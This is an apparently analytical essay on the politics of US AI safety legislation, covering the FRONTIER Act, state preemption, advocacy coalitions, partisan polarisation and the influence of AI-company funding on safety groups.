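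Trahan replied that her draft made the toughest state rules national and let states help enforce them, since many people doubted the Trump administration would. Some warnings were also exaggerated. Tech Oversight Project's *Final No AI Preemption Letter* (2026), written in May, listed a Massachusetts law against deepfake pornography among those at risk. That law punishes people who share such images, and the June text did not affect state laws on how people use AI.

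### What happened to the deal

Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act replaced the draft's safety provisions and narrowed its preemption of state laws. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, assessed both versions. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes him calling the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Leicht also thought the July bill was worth pursuing.

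So the groups were right that a better deal was available, but the July bill was worse by their own standards in two respects. First, the June preemption would have expired after three years, while Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July preemption had no end date. The July preemption would also have taken effect at once, years before there were enough auditors to replace the state rules. Second, the July bill dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, considers the draft's best provision.

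It is much harder to tell whether the advertisements helped. Trahan's office credits seven weeks of feedback for the changes, but that feedback came from unions, state legislators and her own party's AI commission as well as from ARI. The move to floor preemption in November gave ARI what it had asked for, but it came two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, and that victory probably explains the move better than ARI's June advertisements do.

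There is little sign so far of the damage Leicht feared. The three Republicans and three Democrats who released the draft introduced the July bill together. But any legislators who decided never to get involved would go unnoticed, and Obernolte had not endorsed the November version.

The drawback of the alliance will be clearer if Republican senators offer to accept audits in return for temporary preemption, a combination that may be the most likely to become law. ARI could accept only by breaking with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, which has already ruled out such a deal. Its president, Liz Shuler, opposes any preemption of state authority over how companies develop AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

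An early sign of this problem is that an organisation opposes a bill it hasn't read, or can't name a compromise that both it and its allies would accept. Allies can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance on what the alliance covers. For example, they could promise to fight any bill that removes state laws without replacing them, but leave each member free to decide about a bill that offers something in return. They could also show a bill's sponsor their objections to its text before advertising against her. Trahan had only token opposition in her district, so the advertisements could pressure or anger her but could not have threatened her seat.

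### Allies with other priorities

Allies can also weaken a safety campaign without vetoing anything, by putting other goals first. The main argument for accepting that risk is that allies bring power. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with other powerful groups. A March protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people, while the union SEIU alone has about two million members.

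John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, wants the movement to "run full speed ahead" towards people worried about their children or about data centres. He sees these concerns as indirect routes to the subject of extinction risk. When a survey asked 17 safety specialists about their field's mistakes, one of the most common complaints was a related one, that the field was too insular.

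Leicht objects that a movement for every grievance would drop catastrophic risk in the final bargaining. Suppose ten groups of equal weight demand action on AI. Five care most about children, three about jobs, one about data centres and one about catastrophic risk. Congressional leaders who offer a children's chatbot law and money for retraining workers have satisfied eight of the ten. Those eight may then stop campaigning, and the catastrophic risk group will have spent its budget helping to pass their bills without getting the audits it wanted.

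ARI's advertisements, which ignored the draft's rules on frontier safety, are a small example of this. But the FRONTIER Act still deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk, and its audit rules became stricter while the broad alliance was attacking the draft. The audits survived partly because Obernolte and Trahan cared about them, which suggests that a committed sponsor can protect a provision that most of the coalition would give up.

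Broad coalitions also seem better at stopping bills than at passing them. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican whose withdrawal sank the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, was mainly worried about children and musicians. She still helped protect California's and New York's frontier AI bills, which neither governor had yet signed. Opponents of a bill need only agree that it is bad, but supporters of a new law must agree on its contents. In data-centre campaigns, for example, neighbours may want to stop a project that construction unions want to build, and an audit law gives neither group anything.

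A coalition's joint letters are an early sign of whose priorities are winning. If the first letter asks for audits and the third mentions only children and electricity costs, the safety groups in the coalition are gaining nothing by signing. Before signing, they can ask allies to commit to one or two clauses on catastrophic risk and offer help on one of the allies' bills in return. Putting each issue in a separate bill further reduces the risk of losing audits, because leaders can't then remove the audit clause to save the rest.

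Working with more people also makes it harder to control what they say, and opponents can use a single inflammatory clip to discredit a whole coalition. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words.

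### How an issue becomes a party label

Unions and progressive groups supply most of the people in these coalitions, which can lead Republicans to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Research on party cues suggests that this perception could quickly change what voters think of a policy.

In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a strict welfare plan. When he didn't mention the parties, liberal students preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When he told them which party supported a plan, they mostly followed their own party, whatever the plan contained. They also believed they had judged it on its merits.

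In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus gave people strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and immigration. Participants who read that the parties were close together tended to side with the stronger argument. Those who read that the parties were far apart followed their own party, even when it had the weaker argument. If the same is true of AI, news coverage of a party fight could do harm even if neither party changed its position.

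Voters also react against the other party. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of reporting on climate change and found far more statements by Democratic politicians than by Republican sceptics. Republican voters became more doubtful after Democratic messages increased. Timing alone can't prove that the messages caused the doubt, but they also found some evidence for this in an experiment. If they are right, Democratic speeches in favour of AI audits might reduce Republican support for audits.

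Democrats are about to give many such speeches. After the election, Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for Democrats' subpoenas. Greg Casar called the results the "early tremor" of an AI earthquake in politics and wanted the new House majority to protect people from "AI billionaires". Industry donors have sharpened the contrast between the parties. Miller and colleagues report that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million and that Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans.

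Voters are less divided so far. Majorities in both parties see a high risk of AI hacking, and most Republicans oppose a data centre in their own community, though the share is smaller than among Democrats. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China had not resonated where it needed to. Republican politicians therefore have a reason to move towards regulation, provided they can do so without appearing to join the Democrats.

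A small loss of Republican goodwill could have a large effect in the Senate. Suppose eight Republicans might support a bill that needs four of them, and each decides independently. If each has a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, the chance of getting at least four votes is 64 per cent. If a partisan fight lowers each senator's chance to 30 per cent, the chance of getting four falls to 19 per cent. In practice, senators take account of how their colleagues vote, so the outcome is less predictable than this calculation implies.

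Becoming one party's cause isn't always a mistake, since Democrats passed the 2022 climate law without Republican votes. But they used budget reconciliation, which probably can't be used to pass an audit mandate.

### Republican routes to regulation

Republicans who support AI rules give different reasons from Democrats, and often from each other. Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, argues for a clear national framework that keeps the country ahead. Erin Houchin, another sponsor, cites both competition with China and the right of parents and states to protect children. Obernolte has Trump's endorsement and voted against certifying the 2020 election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), so a strict test of allies' commitment to democracy would exclude him.

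Conservative groups describe audits in their own terms. The Alliance for a Better Future praised the FRONTIER Act as a "targeted, risk-based approach" that protects Americans while preserving the country's lead in AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called it "light-touch" because outside auditors would adapt to new technology when fixed rules couldn't. A Democrat might describe the same clause as tough oversight of billionaires, and members of both parties can vote for it as long as neither side has to endorse the other's reasons.

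State politics offers another route. Doug Fiefia signed the legislators' letter against the June draft to defend Utah's right to make its own laws. A week later he beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast, although the White House had opposed his AI bill. His win shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, but one result in one state doesn't prove that Republican voters reward AI regulation.

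These arguments lead to different laws. Houchin wants a single national standard, while Fiefia wants states to stay free to act. Blackburn has drafted the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would make developers take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Sen. Blackburn's office. Such a duty could help a family sue over a chatbot, but it can't replace outside inspection of a model before it causes a disaster. Fiefia's view that Congress should handle catastrophic risks suggests a possible bargain in which Congress sets rules for those risks alone and leaves everything else to the states. But he dislikes even three years of preemption, so any preemption would have to be narrow in scope.

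Advocates can watch for polarisation by asking the same poll question every few months and comparing Democrats' and Republicans' answers. It would be a warning if the gap grew after a round of Democratic hearings, or if Republican sponsors stopped appearing at joint events. The simplest precaution is to keep recruiting sponsors in pairs, one from each party, as the FRONTIER Act's backers did for its introduction. Democrats could also let Republicans present the bill first and share the credit for it, though this would be a real sacrifice for a party that has just won an election partly by attacking technology companies.

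### When an AI company pays for the campaign

Political spending can make a low-profile policy question contentious. Leicht argues that heavy spending makes every race it touches about AI, and that opponents can cancel it out with much less money. His main example is the New York primary, where the two networks together spent over $20 million and the early favourite won. Safety groups that move their money from candidates to bills are likely to face the same opponent, since Leading the Future set up Build American AI in 2025 to run advertisements about legislation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

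Another problem for Public First is that its best-known donor, Anthropic, would be subject to the rules the group wants. Critics suspect that Anthropic supports these rules because they would hurt its competitors more. The economist George Stigler made the classic version of this argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he held that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by making it harder for new companies to enter the market.

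An audit law could work that way, because an audit costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million, or $15 million over three years. That is 1.5 per cent of spending for a developer that spends $1 billion on AI in that time, and 0.03 per cent for one that spends $50 billion. The rules could also burden companies with a different business model, such as those that let anyone download their models, which Anthropic does not do with Claude.

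Anthropic replies that the rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. The audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act supports this claim, since it applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. A start-up wouldn't need an auditor until it had spent that much, and 1.5 per cent of spending is unlikely to stop it. Anthropic has also called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, which they could use against Anthropic's own.

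Anthropic's record doesn't settle whether it supports regulation in order to burden its rivals. In 2024 it asked California to soften SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with such a plan but is what one would expect from a company protecting its own interests. A company can also believe in a rule and profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws raised demand for illegal liquor.

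Legislators therefore shouldn't reject a clause because Anthropic likes it, but they should ask who would pay for it and who could avoid it. In July, for example, ARI objected that the FRONTIER Act lets developers decide whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweigh the dangers. That discretion suits every large developer, including the one that funds ARI's sister organisation.

Suspicion is likely to grow. Leicht expects many employees of frontier developers to become very rich when their companies go public, and some will give to safety groups. Voters may not distinguish between a gift from Anthropic and one from an engineer who owns its shares. A group can tell it has a problem when news reports about its bill begin with its donor, or when legislators who like the bill decline to appear publicly with the group.

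Public First Action could answer some of the doubts by naming all its donors and limiting how much of its budget comes from any one company. Both steps would cost it money, since some donors want privacy and Anthropic may have supplied about 40 per cent of its funds. It would also help if the group publicly disagreed with a donor over a clause the donor cares about.

### One funding channel or many

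Leicht's remedy is to build many separate organisations, each with its own donors, policies and political allies. A candidate on the populist right may listen to a donor who worries about AI but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist may avoid groups tied to an AI company. Separate groups could approach both candidates. They would also be harder to portray as one conspiracy, and if one group's policy turned out to be wrong, the others would not have relied entirely on it.

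He sees two uses for political money: giving politicians a reason to care about AI safety and getting them elected. He argues that donors should first make sure someone in every part of each party has a reason to care about it, because elections absorb ever larger sums for little gain.

The case for one disciplined organisation, which Leicht says he takes seriously, starts from the belief that Democrats will lead any regulation of technology. Democrats can't easily win without unions and child-safety groups, so donors should accept those allies' terms and fund a single strategy. A single organisation can also make more credible promises. A senator who takes a political risk for a bill wants to know that safety groups will defend her, and an assurance from one of six rival groups means less to her if the other five might attack her.

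Having more groups also increases the chance of an embarrassing mistake. Suppose each group has a 10 per cent chance a year of running an advertisement or hiring a spokesman that causes a scandal. With five groups, the chance of at least one scandal is 41 per cent. If politicians can tell the groups apart, each scandal damages only a fifth of the movement, so the expected harm is no greater than with a single group. But if they regard all five as "the AI safety people", each scandal damages the whole movement.

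Leicht's plan therefore depends on the groups actually being independent. Five organisations with the same donors would look like one organisation using five names, and reporters would eventually find the connection. Real independence would also have drawbacks, because experienced political staff are scarce and, as he admits, the good ones won't let donors dictate their tactics. He also warns that easy money will attract people who mainly want the money.

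The response to the FRONTIER Act is modest evidence in favour of variety among safety groups. Nearly all the prominent groups rejected the draft in June, but in July they divided. Encode and AVERI, which wants mandatory audits, praised the bill while asking for changes, and ARI stressed its remaining flaws. Trahan could quote the praise to colleagues, while ARI's criticism kept up the pressure for the floor she later adopted. A single organisation would have had to choose between encouraging her and pushing her.

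Democrats have enough House votes and plenty of organisations urging them to regulate, so another group aimed at them would add little. A new group would be more useful for seeking the four Republican votes missing in the Senate. Public First's Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, but it shares leaders and a reputation with the rest of the network. A separate group with conservative staff, named donors and no promises to the AFL-CIO could tell a Republican senator that it would accept three years of narrow preemption in return for audits, then spend money defending the senator if they agreed.
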